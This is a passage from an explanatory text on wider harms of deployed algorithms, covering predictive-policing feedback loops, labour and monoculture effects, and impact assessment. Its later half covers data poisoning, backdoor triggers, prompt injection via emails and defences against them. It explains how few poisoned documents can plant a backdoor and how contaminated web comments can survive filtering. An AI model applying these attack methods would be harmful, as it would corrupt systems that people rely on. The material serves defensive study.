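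*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop as an urn containing one ball for each recorded incident, coloured by district. Every day someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the only patrol to that ball's district. If the officer discovers a crime, a new ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The model assumes, in the system's favour, that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go.

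Suppose that districts A and B have exactly the same crime rate, but that A starts with six recorded incidents and B with four. The first five days might go like this:

| Day | Chance that the patrol goes to A | Patrol goes to | Crime found? | Records afterwards (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | A | Yes | 7, 4 |
| 2 | 64% | A | No | 7, 4 |
| 3 | 64% | B | Yes | 7, 5 |
| 4 | 58% | A | Yes | 8, 5 |
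| 5 | 62% | A | Yes | 9, 5 |

On the sixth day, the chance of a patrol in A is 64%, although A is no more dangerous than B. Other sequences would give other results, but A's share does not tend to return to 50%. At the start, the next recorded incident has a 60% chance of coming from A, which would raise A's share to 7/11, and a 40% chance of coming from B, which would lower it to 6/11. A's expected share is therefore 0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6, the same as its starting share.

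In the long run, A's share of patrols settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the initial counts, six and four. This value has about a 75% chance of being above half and about a 27% chance of being above 70%. A longer history makes the imbalance more stable. If the districts began with 609 and 379 records, A's share would very probably always stay between 58% and 65%.

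The outcome is different if one district really has slightly more crime. Let *a* and *b* be the numbers of records for A and B, and let *p* and *q* be the chances that a patrol finds crime in each. The chance that the next recorded incident comes from B is then

*bq* ÷ (*ap* + *bq*)

Suppose that a patrol has a 10% chance of finding crime in A and an 11% chance in B. B then has 52.4% of the crime and ought to get 52.4% of the patrols. But the formula gives B more than its current share of new records at every point along the way:

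| B's share of patrols | B's share of new records |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 60% | 62.3% |
| 80% | 81.5% |
| 95% | 95.4% |

B's share therefore keeps rising, and Ensign and colleagues prove that it eventually reaches 100%. A one-point difference in crime would leave A with no patrols.

A complete takeover can take a very long time, however. Leaving chance aside, if each district started with ten records, B would reach 60% after about 1,400 recorded incidents but would need about 160,000 to reach 70%. With such similar crime rates, a police department would be more likely to notice an early imbalance that persisted than a complete takeover. The process is faster when the crime rates differ more, or when the software discards old records so that each new one counts for more.

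Both conditions applied when Ensign and colleagues simulated policing in two districts of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rate. One district had 56.7% of the crime. They removed 1% of the balls from the model's urn each day to imitate software with a limited memory, and within 1,000 simulated days the model was sending every patrol to the district with more crime.

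Reports from residents weaken the loop, because people can call the police from a district without patrols. When the researchers weighted reported and discovered incidents equally, the model still settled on the wrong share, but their formula puts that share at about 60% for these two districts, much closer to 56.7% than to 100%. The danger is therefore greatest for offences that residents seldom report, such as drug possession.

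### Correcting the loop

Ensign and colleagues propose that police discard some of the discovered incidents before entering the rest into the software, dropping a larger share from districts they patrol more often. If district A gets 90% of the patrols and district B gets 10%, police would drop each incident discovered in A with a probability of 90% and each one discovered in B with a probability of 10%.

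Suppose that A gets 900 of 1,000 patrols and B gets 100, with the same crime rates of 10% and 11%. Officers find 90 incidents in A and 11 in B, so A looks about eight times as dangerous. After the correction, about 9 remain for A and 9.9 for B, which matches the true ratio of 10 to 11. Survey statisticians similarly give less weight to people who were more likely to be sampled. Police can apply the correction without access to the software's code because it changes only the input. In 300 one-year simulations of PredPol, the uncorrected predictions varied wildly, while the corrected ones fluctuated around the right ratio.

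In this example, the correction requires the police to throw away about 80 of their 101 records. A smaller sample makes the predictions noisier, and the results for PredPol did remain noisy. The police could instead keep every record and give it a lower weight.

A more serious limitation is that the method assumes that what officers observe and residents report reflects the true crime rate. If officers stop people more readily in one district, or residents of another distrust the police and don't call them, the corrected data will still be wrong. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might then fail. They tested it only in simulations, and mostly with two districts at a time. The method also assumes that patrols should be proportional to crime, but some residents might reasonably prefer fewer drug arrests to a more accurate distribution of them.

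### Effects beyond any one deployer's control

Starbucks could have changed its software and Chicago its dispatch rules, but some harms would continue even if one organisation acted well. The 2019 structural perspective was meant to capture these harms. Evidence of them is growing but is weaker than the evidence from Chicago.

Competition between AI developers is one source of these side effects. Bengio and colleagues explain that a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, and that governments face a similar choice when they see AI as a matter of national strength. In a hypothetical example, two developers share a market worth 100. Testing costs a developer 5, and skipping it leads to accidents that cost the developer 10. If only one developer skips testing, it releases first and takes 70 of the 100.

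| | Rival tests | Rival skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 45 | 25 |
| Developer skips testing | 60 | 40 |

Each developer does better by skipping testing whatever its rival does, so both skip it and each ends up with 40, when both could have had 45. These figures leave out the damage to everyone else. Real developers do not always behave this way, since 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. But most such measures are voluntary, and Bengio and colleagues found little evidence of how well they work over time. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much testing a developer would have done without competitors.

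Job losses are easier to count but hard to attribute. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs blamed on AI, against 319,000 new construction jobs building data centres. The layoffs go back to May 2023 and average about 5,000 a month, but only about 1,200 came in October 2026. Even if total employment rises, a laid-off graphic designer is unlikely to become an electrician on a building site.

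The count is uncertain. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, notes that the bank has not shown how it arrived at the figure. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, doubts that automation alone explains the layoffs, because there is little evidence that generative AI has made workplaces more productive. Companies might also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. But a count of layoffs misses people whom companies never hired.

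Young people starting their careers may be the main victims so far. Bengio and colleagues cite national studies from the United States and Denmark that found no link between AI and total employment. Other studies found that since late 2022 employment has fallen among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while it held steady or grew among older workers in the same jobs. Faisal reports that a Stanford study from August 2026 put the shortfall for exposed workers aged 22 to 25 at about 19%. Each employer may have a good reason to hire one fewer trainee, but if most do, young people lose a route into the profession and employers later run short of experienced staff.

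A different problem arises when many organisations rely on the same or similar models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits the basic theory to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off, because everyone makes the same mistakes. A good applicant wrongly rejected by one employer may be hired by another, but if all employers use the same software, she may not get a single interview.

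Different models often make the same errors, so using several of them helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did the most accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts. On 568 yes-or-no questions about future events, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

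Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all 20 firms had used the same model and job description, 75% would have got none.

Not all of these rejections are mistakes, since 20 perfect recruiters would also agree about who was unqualified. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a related criticism of the whole field, arguing that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models and on which models and questions one includes. Some choices make the effect almost disappear. For example, a trick question could lead several independent models to the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues also cite an argument that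 shared models can benefit applicants on average, because about as many people get jobs and those with several offers can choose between them. Even so, the harm falls on the people whom every firm rejects, and no single firm can see it happening.

### Assessing a system before adoption

Impact assessments are the usual tool against second-order effects. Hoffmann recommends a separate assessment for each use, because the same software can be harmless in one setting and damaging in another. The assessor needs to know how the system works and how people do their jobs now. Much of that knowledge can only come from the people concerned, so consulting them is essential.

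| Case | Question before adoption | Who could help to answer it | What to measure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starbucks | How much will hours and notice vary? | Baristas and store managers | Each worker's weekly hours and days of notice |
| Chicago | How much police time will alerts take, and from which other work? | Dispatchers and patrol officers | Time from a 911 call to dispatch |
| Predictive policing | Will patrols change the data that the software learns from? | Police analysts and local residents | Crimes found per patrol in each district |

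Consultation has to protect the people who take part. The barista who feared losing hours would have been unlikely to criticise the software in front of her manager, and more likely to answer honestly in an anonymous survey or through a union. Consultation should also include people who never deal with the system directly. In Chicago these were residents who might call 911 about a burglary or a heart attack.

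Legislators in several places have proposed or adopted requirements for impact assessments, but there is little evidence that assessments change decisions. Hoffmann recommends them but cites no deployment that an assessment stopped or altered. Tan and colleagues describe a Canadian government questionnaire that covers social, economic and environmental effects as well as procedural fairness. But it lacks a clear list of possible impacts and does not examine the system in detail. They also warn that assessors tend to measure whatever is easy to compute, and that assessments create no accountability unless organisations face consequences for ignoring them.

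Missouri's home-care algorithm is a more encouraging example, because the state adopted a milder version after outsiders audited the draft. The audit was public scrutiny rather than a formal impact assessment, and the state might have changed its plans anyway. Still, the case suggests that an effective assessment needs a specific prediction, published while the deployer can still change course. Governments could collect better evidence by requiring deployers to publish their plans before and after each assessment. If the plans almost never changed, that would suggest the assessments had little effect.

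### Measuring effects after launch

An evaluation should compare the people or places the system affects with similar ones it does not, before and after the change. Chicago made another such comparison possible in September 2024, when it switched off its gunshot detectors. UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reports that response times to the most urgent calls in areas with sensors fell by an average of 4.2 minutes over the next six months.

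That figure is misleading on its own, because crime and police work vary with the seasons. When the researchers compared the first nine months of 2024 with the same months of 2025, the improvement shrank to 2.36 minutes. Areas that had never had sensors also improved, by 1.10 minutes, probably mainly for reasons other than the end of the programme. Subtracting that improvement leaves a rough estimate of 1.26 minutes for the effect, less than a third of the original figure.

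Even this estimate is open to challenge. The city had installed sensors where gun violence was worst, so those areas may have gained more from other changes, such as new violence prevention programmes. Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026) reports that the alderman who chairs the city council's public safety committee planned to challenge the method, while the mayor, who had ended the programme, supported the report. *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*, by the vendor SoundThinking, objects that the analysis is a descriptive comparison that cannot establish cause. This is a fair criticism, but Topper and Ferrazares reached a similar conclusion with a stronger method, and they studied the system's introduction instead of its removal.

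SoundThinking has a better argument that the analysis leaves out the system's benefits. It cites a University of Chicago Crime Lab estimate that ShotSpotter helped save about 85 gunshot victims a year in the city. An independent study of Chicago and Kansas City also found benefits. Chicago Justice Project's *What does the science say about ShotSpotter?* (2024), an interview with the study's first author, reports gains including faster responses to gunfire and better recovery of evidence, but no fall in gun crime. A full evaluation would weigh these benefits against the delays for other callers. A police department that measured only how quickly officers reached shootings would have missed those delays and judged the system a success.

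Such studies depend on access to data. Both groups of researchers in Chicago obtained police records through freedom of information requests, which generally do not apply to private companies. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have little access to records of how people use chatbots and struggle to link AI use to hiring and wages. Companies have legitimate concerns about privacy and trade secrets, but they could let approved researchers analyse the data on a secure computer without taking copies. Researchers also need records from before a system's launch, so deployers should start collecting them in advance.

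### Rules that apply to everyone

Voluntary restraint works badly when it puts a company at a disadvantage, or when managers under pressure can quietly ignore it. New York City therefore sets minimum standards for schedules. Under its Fair Workweek Law, fast-food employers must give 14 days' notice, pay extra for changes, and offer new shifts to existing staff before hiring. If they schedule a worker to close and then open the next morning, they need the worker's written consent and must pay an extra $100. The law applies whether a manager or a program draws up the schedule, so the city does not have to prove anything about an algorithm.

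*Mayor Adams, DCWP Announce $38 Million Settlement With Starbucks* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2025) describes how the city enforced the law. After dozens of complaints, investigators examined data from more than 300 Starbucks locations and found over 500,000 violations since 2021. The company agreed to pay $38.9 million, most of it to more than 15,000 workers at $50 for each week worked. The announcement does not mention the software, so it is unclear how far automated scheduling was to blame. Passing the law was not enough to stop the violations, which continued for years before the settlement.

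The same approach could change the incentives for AI developers. In the two-company example, a fine of 20 for skipping tests would reduce the payoffs for skipping to 40 and 20, below the 45 and 25 for testing. Each company would then do better by testing, whatever its rival did. The rule would have to cover all serious competitors, which is difficult when some are in other countries.

Correlated failures need oversight of a whole market. An employer that switches to another model achieves little if the new one makes the same mistakes, but a regulator with data from many employers could count the applicants whom all of them reject. Job losses are harder to address with a single rule, because the same software often both raises productivity and displaces workers. Bengio and colleagues report mixed results from retraining programmes, so a government should also consider direct support for people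 who lose their income.

### Whether anyone could have foreseen the harm

A deployer may object, with some justification, that nobody can predict how thousands of people will react to a new system. Bengio and colleagues say that tests before deployment cannot reveal every way a model may fail, and that it is often unclear in advance whether a system will replace workers or help them. An assessment that listed every imaginable effect would also be too long to be useful.

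But deployers could have predicted the effects in the main cases fairly easily. Baristas could have told their employer that three days' notice of their shifts makes it hard to arrange childcare. Chicago had tested gunshot detectors in small areas several times before 2017, and could probably have used the number of alerts to estimate how many officers a larger system would need.

For effects that really are unforeseeable, the deployer can introduce the system in stages, watch for anything getting worse, and be willing to stop if it does, even without having predicted the cause. This works best with broad measures, such as complaints, staff workload and the quality of neighbouring services. A police department that routinely tracked all its response times could have noticed the delays without suspecting that the microphones were causing them.

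Chicago's experience shows that introducing a system in stages is not enough on its own. The city began with the most violent districts and extended the system to others over 16 months. This allowed Topper and Ferrazares to compare districts, but their study appeared years after the expansion ended. To protect the public, the city would have had to compare the districts itself before each new stage and decide beforehand what increase in response times would make it pause the expansion.

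Staged deployment also works poorly for harms that appear only at scale or after several years. A trial of hiring software at one company could not show that 20 companies would reject the same people, and a six-month pilot would end long before a shortage of trainees became a shortage of experienced staff. Detecting these effects requires monitoring the whole market for years, and individual deployers have neither the data nor much reason to do that.

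## Data poisoning and other weaknesses of learned models

Police patrols can unintentionally distort the records used to train predictive policing software. An attacker can also distort a model's training data on purpose, and the deployer may then use the resulting model for years without noticing. The attacker may be impossible to find, so prevention depends mostly on the people who collect the data, train the model and decide what it is allowed to do.

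### Why learned models have weaknesses of their own

A reviewer can read the rules of ordinary software, and an outsider needs access to the code to change them. A learned model gets its rules from data, so anyone who influences the data influences the model. If a bank trains a fraud detector partly on customers' reports of which payments were genuine, a group of customers can change what the detector treats as normal by filing false reports, without breaking into the bank's computers. A reviewer cannot tell which reports were false by reading the finished model, which is a long list of numbers.

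Language models learn from far more text than people can check. A model with 13 billion parameters might learn from 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 1,500 years to finish. Much of this text comes from public websites, where strangers can add to it.

Language models also receive instructions and data through the same channel. When an assistant summarises an email, it processes the user's request and the email as one stream of text, so it may follow an instruction a stranger has hidden in the email. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a decades-old flaw in databases that let attackers slip commands into fields meant for data. It also notes that widely used learning algorithms have no security proofs like those that support modern cryptography, and most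 defences are in use because they seem to work.

### The NIST taxonomy of attacks

Vassilev and colleagues' report is the taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025. It covers predictive AI, such as a fraud detector, and generative AI, such as a chatbot, and classifies attacks in four ways:

- Stage: the attacker acts while the developer is training the model or after deployment.
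- Goal: an attack on availability makes the system slow or useless, one on integrity makes it give the wrong outputs that the attacker wants, and one on privacy reveals confidential information. For generative AI there is a fourth goal, misuse, in which someone tries to get around the restrictions on what a model may produce.
- Access: the attacker may control training data, the model's parameters, its source code, its inputs or the documents it reads while working. Some attackers can only send it queries.
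- Knowledge: a "white-box" attacker knows everything about the system, a "black-box" attacker knows little or nothing, and a "grey-box" attacker is somewhere in between.

Five kinds of attack come up most often:

- Poisoning: the attacker corrupts the training data or the model itself.
- Backdoor: the attacker plants a hidden behaviour and its trigger, such as a particular phrase.
- Evasion: the attacker alters an input so that a sound model misreads it. For example, researchers have made vision systems mistake stop signs for speed limit signs.
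- Prompt injection: the attacker puts instructions into text that a language model reads. The attacker may be the user, or a third party who has planted the instructions in a web page or email.
- Data extraction: the attacker gets a model to reveal training data or other private information. Merely learning that someone's record was in the training data can be harmful, for instance if the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease.

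| Attack | Stage | Main goals | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training | Availability, integrity | Some training data, or the model |
| Backdoor | Planted in training, used after deployment | Integrity, misuse | Training data or the model, then inputs |
| Evasion | Deployment | Integrity | Inputs |
| Prompt injection by the user | Deployment | Misuse, privacy, integrity | Queries |
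| Prompt injection by a third party | Deployment | Availability, integrity, privacy | Documents or pages the model reads |
| Data extraction | Deployment | Privacy | Queries |

Testers should usually assume a white-box attacker, even though most real attackers know less, because a defence that relies on secrecy fails once attackers learn the secret. The taxonomy excludes errors that occur without an attacker, so it does not cover the Arkansas miscalculation. Its misuse goal overlaps with deliberate misuse, since a user who tricks a chatbot into helping with a crime has a harmful aim and also exploits a weakness in the model.

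### How poisoning works

Poisoning is an optimisation problem with two levels. Let *C* be the clean data, *P* the corrupted data and *θ* the model's parameters. The developer looks for the parameters with the lowest training loss *L*, which measures how badly the model fits its examples:

*θ*\*(*P*) = the *θ* that minimises *L*(*θ*; *C* and *P* together)

The attacker chooses the corrupted data so that the resulting model does as well as possible on the attacker's own measure of success, *G*:

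choose *P*, with at most *n* examples, to maximise *G*(*θ*\*(*P*))

The attacker cannot set the model's parameters *θ* directly and has to anticipate how the poisoned examples *P* will affect training. The developer can do everything correctly and still produce a poisoned model, because fitting the corrupted examples also lowers the loss.

The amount of false data an attacker needs depends on the attacker's goal. Suppose a state predicts hours of home care by averaging past assessments, and the average is 20. An insider who wants to lower it to 18 by adding false records of zero hours needs one for every nine genuine records, so 100 for 900 genuine records and 10,000 for 90,000. The false records must make up 10% of the data, however large the dataset is, because the genuine records pull the average back toward 20.

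Now suppose the state keeps a separate average for records containing a code that no genuine record has. The false records alone determine that average, whether the state has 900 genuine records or 90,000. A backdoor is roughly similar, since clean data without the trigger do little to weaken the hidden behaviour. A neural network is much more complicated than a table of averages and needs a certain number of examples to learn to connect the trigger with the behaviour. But the comparison suggests why the number of corrupted examples could matter more than their share of the data.

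An attacker's goal also affects how easy the attack is to notice. Poisoning that damages the whole model usually shows up as a fall in accuracy. A backdoor, or an attack on a few chosen cases, barely changes average accuracy, so an ordinary test before launch is likely to miss it.

The documented attacks outside laboratories hit systems that kept learning from the public after release. Vassilev and colleagues list the attack on Microsoft's Tay chatbot, attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter with millions of emails, and altered ransomware samples submitted to the malware-checking service VirusTotal to make it misclassify that ransomware. A developer can reduce this risk by holding new data back and testing each updated model before release, but a spam filter will miss new kinds of spam during the delay.

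### Why a constant number matters more than a percentage

Earlier studies of language models generally assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and 6 to 260 billion training tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 corrupted documents into each training set. These documents were meant to create a simple, low-stakes backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

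The backdoor did not work reliably with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured success by perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a piece of text is. A rise of 50 already means noticeably worse writing, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

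The table compares this result with an attack that needs 0.1% of the training tokens, a figure from earlier research. The comparison uses the study's average of 1,680 tokens per corrupted document and its standard 20 training tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents needed at 0.1% | Share of tokens in 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
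| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |

Larger training sets do not make attacks harder when attackers need a constant number of poisoned documents rather than a percentage of the data. They may make attacks easier, because text can enter from more places. An assurance that 99.99% of the data is clean is also of little value. In 260 billion tokens, the remaining 0.01% is 26 million tokens, about 62 times as many as in the 250 documents.

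Other experiments by Souly and colleagues supported the same conclusion. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. Another targeted fine-tuning, the later, smaller round of training that adapts a model to a task. The researchers corrupted the fine-tuning data so that the model would comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the success of this more serious attack.

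These results do not show that anyone could easily corrupt a commercial product. The largest model in the study was much smaller than today's leading ones, and the researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first round of training would survive realistic safety training. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it remains unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen text into the training data at all, rather than the exact number of documents.

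### How much contaminated text could survive filtering

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated in July 2026 how often text could get through by one route, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They simulated the process on stored web pages to avoid harming real sites. Their estimate has three factors:

- 3.4% of pages had a comment section. The sample was 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use.
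- 71.9% of the test comments were still there after software had reduced the pages to plain text.
- 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters that decide what goes into the training data.

Multiplying these gives the share of crawled pages that could carry contaminated text into the final data:

3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

The 0.13% figure measures exposure to poisoning and does not mean that anyone has corrupted those pages. Graf and colleagues note that it is higher than Wikipedia's share of one large training collection, which is 0.067% of documents. The comparison is rough because the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, while Wikipedia's 0.067% is a share of a collection that developers have already filtered.

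The last factor is the product of three pass rates. Simple rules about length, repetition and blocked addresses let through 28.8% of the pages, a language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality filter kept 47.1% of the rest. The next table shows the effect of hypothetical stricter measures. Its last column gives the number of randomly chosen pages an attacker would have to contaminate for 250 of them to get through.

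| Measure | Share that gets through | Pages per 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Filters as tested | 0.13% | about 190,000 |
| Half of the comment sections closed to strangers | 0.07% | about 370,000 |
| Quality filter keeps 20% of pages instead of 47.1% | 0.06% | about 440,000 |
| Text extraction removes nine in ten of the comments it now keeps | 0.013% | about 1.9 million |

A stricter quality filter has limited value against contamination. The filters removed most pages whether or not they were contaminated, keeping 7.2% of pages with their natural comments and 5.5% of pages with test comments. A developer who discards half the pages and then crawls twice as many to replace them ends up with the same number of contaminated documents. Removing the comments avoids this problem because the developer can keep the article, although some useful discussion is lost.

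The estimate could be too high or too low for a particular company. It relies on one public set of filters, and commercial developers may crawl and filter differently. Some websites also block automated comments in ways that a stored page does not show.

Graf and colleagues then measured the effect on models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They added invented question-and-answer pairs that favoured one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault, and checked which brand each model preferred. When this text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, the preference for the favoured brand rose by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and the largest model.

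Later training on clean conversations and safety examples weakened the effect, especially in larger models. The smallest model kept a shift of 7.4 points, or about 40% of the original, while the largest kept 2.6 points, or about 14%. Before this later training, the lowest dose, 0.001% of tokens, produced a shift of 3.0 points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest. The largest model had 20 times as much training data, so the same percentage meant 20 times as much corrupted text. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the amount of corrupted text matters more than its share of the training data.

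Relying on later training to remove backdoors would be unwise. Training on ordinary conversation can weaken a mild brand preference, but those conversations may never include a backdoor's trigger. Souly and colleagues call the earlier evidence inconclusive. They cite one study in which gibberish backdoors survived later training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. In another, backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but the researchers had planted them after the first round of training.

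### Records, filters and supply-chain checks

The developer's first protection is to know where its data came from. For each source, a useful record would show who could edit it, when the developer collected it and which models learned from it. If a model later misbehaves, investigators can use "poison forensics" to trace the behaviour to the training examples responsible. They can then check what else came from the same source, which is much harder without records.

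Developers should also check that data has not changed since someone last approved it. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and anyone who later takes over an address can change its content. The publisher can supply a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the content does, and the developer can compare it with the hash of the downloaded file. A matching hash proves only that the file is the same, so it does not help if the original was already corrupt.

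Some filters discard training examples that differ sharply from the rest, and others discard examples that lower the model's accuracy. The second kind is poorly suited to backdoors, which leave accuracy almost unchanged, and it would require an enormous amount of computation with billions of documents. According to Vassilev and colleagues, filters work better when the attacker has corrupted a large part of the data, which a constant-number attack does not need to do.

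Even so, an imperfect filter can help. If it had removed 150 of the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the remaining 100 would have been too few for a reliable backdoor. False alarms also do less harm here than in monitoring customers, because wrongly discarding a web page doesn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing. But a determined attacker could plant more documents, and a filter that removes unusual text may remove text in dialects and minority languages, which would make the model work less well for people who speak them.

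Graf and colleagues suggest filters that account for where text comes from. Developers could treat comments differently from articles, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and compare copies of a page over time to see what strangers have added. Website owners could require a login or limit how often someone can post. Rewriting the training text with software is less dependable, because in their tests it removed gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the false claims.

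Some methods guarantee that a limited number of corrupted examples cannot change an answer. For example, a developer could split its data into 1,001 parts, train a separate model on each and let the models vote. Each corrupted document affects only one model, so 250 documents can affect at most 250 votes. If 800 models would have answered correctly on clean data, at least 550 still will, which is a majority. The method is practical for small classifiers, but training 1,001 large language models, each on a thousandth of the text, would be expensive, and the models would perform poorly.

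Many deployers never see the training data because they start from somebody else's model. They should find out who trained it, download it from a trusted source and scan the files for ordinary malicious code. These steps will not reveal a backdoor in the model's parameters, and such a backdoor can survive further training by the deployer. Deployers should also test the exact version they will use. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a model looked harmless at full precision but became harmful after it was compressed to run on cheaper hardware.

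### Defences against attacks after deployment

A model trained on clean data can still be vulnerable to evasion, prompt injection and data extraction. A common defence against evasion is adversarial training, in which the developer adds altered inputs, labelled with the correct answers, to the training data. This works best against alterations like those used in training and may reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. It also takes a lot of computation for models that handle images, sound and text together, because there are so many combinations to cover.

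Developers can defend against prompt injection by training a model to give the user's instructions priority over text from elsewhere, marking outside text as untrusted, or filtering out anything that looks like a command. None of these measures stops every attack, and the filters can also remove harmless text, such as a request in a legitimate email to "forward this to your manager".

Differential privacy addresses data extraction by limiting how much any one person's record can affect the result, usually by adding random noise. Including or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^*ε*, where *ε* is the method's main parameter. With *ε* = 1, the factor is about 2.7. The 2020 US census used *ε* = 19.61, for which the factor exceeds 300 million. The actual protection may be much better than this worst case, but it is hard to measure. A smaller *ε*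 gives a stronger guarantee and usually a less accurate model.

### Scans of finished models

A deployer who cannot inspect the data can test the model for signs of poisoning. Three scanning studies from 2026 had some success, but all of them gave the tester a good idea of what to look for.

*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner for finding models that write insecure code. Such code can work correctly and look normal to a programmer. The scanner asks a model for many pieces of code and checks whether the same dangerous structure keeps appearing, even when names and other details differ. It was over 97% accurate on 117 models, but the tester has to name the types of security flaw in advance. The study covered only three types, so a good result is little evidence about other types.

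*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) describes a scanner that compares a fine-tuned model with the original. It first finds the tasks on which the two differ most, then searches the new model's answers for recurring unexpected content. The researchers tested it on 108 models they had poisoned to insert such content into one kind of task. The attack worked well in 53 of these models, and the scanner identified the right task in 45 of those 53. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the scanner's list of 141 tasks, it classified 100 of the 108 models as clean.

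Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with backdoors for *ToxScreen*. They gave the defender full access to a model's parameters and said which behaviour to look for, but withheld the trigger. The most successful method tried about 24,000 candidate words and ranked them by how strongly each set off the behaviour. It ranked the real trigger first in 14 of 28 tests, but the researchers had included the trigger among the candidates. Methods that searched for a trigger mathematically never found it. Some backdoors, such as one that makes a model negative whenever a certain person comes up, have no fixed phrase to find.

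Scanners can also flag clean models. Sun and colleagues wrongly flagged one of 30. Suppose a company scans 1,000 fine-tuned models, of which 10 contain a successful attack. At the study's rates, it would flag about eight of those 10 and 33 of the clean ones, so only about one flag in five would be correct. Widening the search can produce more false alarms. When Sun and colleagues ran the second step on all 141 tasks instead of a shortlist of three, they wrongly flagged 21 of the 30 clean models.

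A clean scan is also weak evidence, so testers should look for indirect signs as well. Hughes and colleagues found that some backdoors changed a model's score on a test of truthfulness by up to 10 percentage points while barely affecting its other scores. A tester can only recognize such a change by knowing what the score should have been.

### What the defences cannot guarantee

Better tools may not remove this uncertainty. Vassilev and colleagues describe theoretical work on backdoors that no practical test could detect. Another result shows that, without assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural pattern in the data. For example, a spam filter that flags "free prize" has learned a useful pattern, while one that always accepts messages containing an odd phrase may have a backdoor. Both filters link certain words to an answer, and the data alone may not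 show that somebody planted the link in the second filter.

Training away bad behaviour also has limits. According to one result, if a model has any chance of behaving in a certain way, some prompt can bring that behaviour out. An attacker may therefore still be able to obtain a harmful answer that safety training has made rare. Testing is still useful, because closing the easy routes can make an attack take more effort than most attackers are willing to make.

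Published results often make defences look better than they are. Researchers use different tests, which makes their figures hard to compare, and they may not try hard to break their own defences. New defences often seem strong until someone tries an attack their designers did not expect. A buyer should therefore ask who has attacked the defence and whether the attackers knew how it worked. The buyer should also ask how the defence affects accuracy and fairness, since improving robustness, accuracy or fairness can make one of the others worse.

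### Limits on what a model may do alone

A deployer that cannot prove a model is sound can still limit the damage an unsound one could do. Vassilev and colleagues recommend treating models as untrusted components and designing systems on the assumption that an attacker may control the models' output. This protects against both poisoning and prompt injection, even if no one detects the attack.

If an assistant can read a company's email and make payments, a hidden instruction in an invoice could lead it to send money to a criminal. The company could split the work between two models. One would read the emails but have no power to act, and would pass on only the supplier's name, the invoice number and the amount. The second could prepare a payment, but ordinary software would check that the supplier was on an approved list, and an employee would have to approve large sums. An attacker might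 still change the amount, but could not add a new bank account.

The same idea works for predictive models. A hospital using a model that recommends blood thinner doses could use ordinary code to send any dose change above a set limit to a pharmacist. That would stop some of the extreme changes in the warfarin experiment, regardless of their cause. The limit would need exceptions, since some patients need a large change.

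These measures make a system slower and less convenient, and a tired employee may approve whatever appears on the screen. They also help little when the output itself is the harm. A chatbot that slightly favours one vaccine maker can mislead people without any special permissions. Detecting this bias would require regularly comparing its answers with those of other models or with independent evidence.

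### Patching and disclosure

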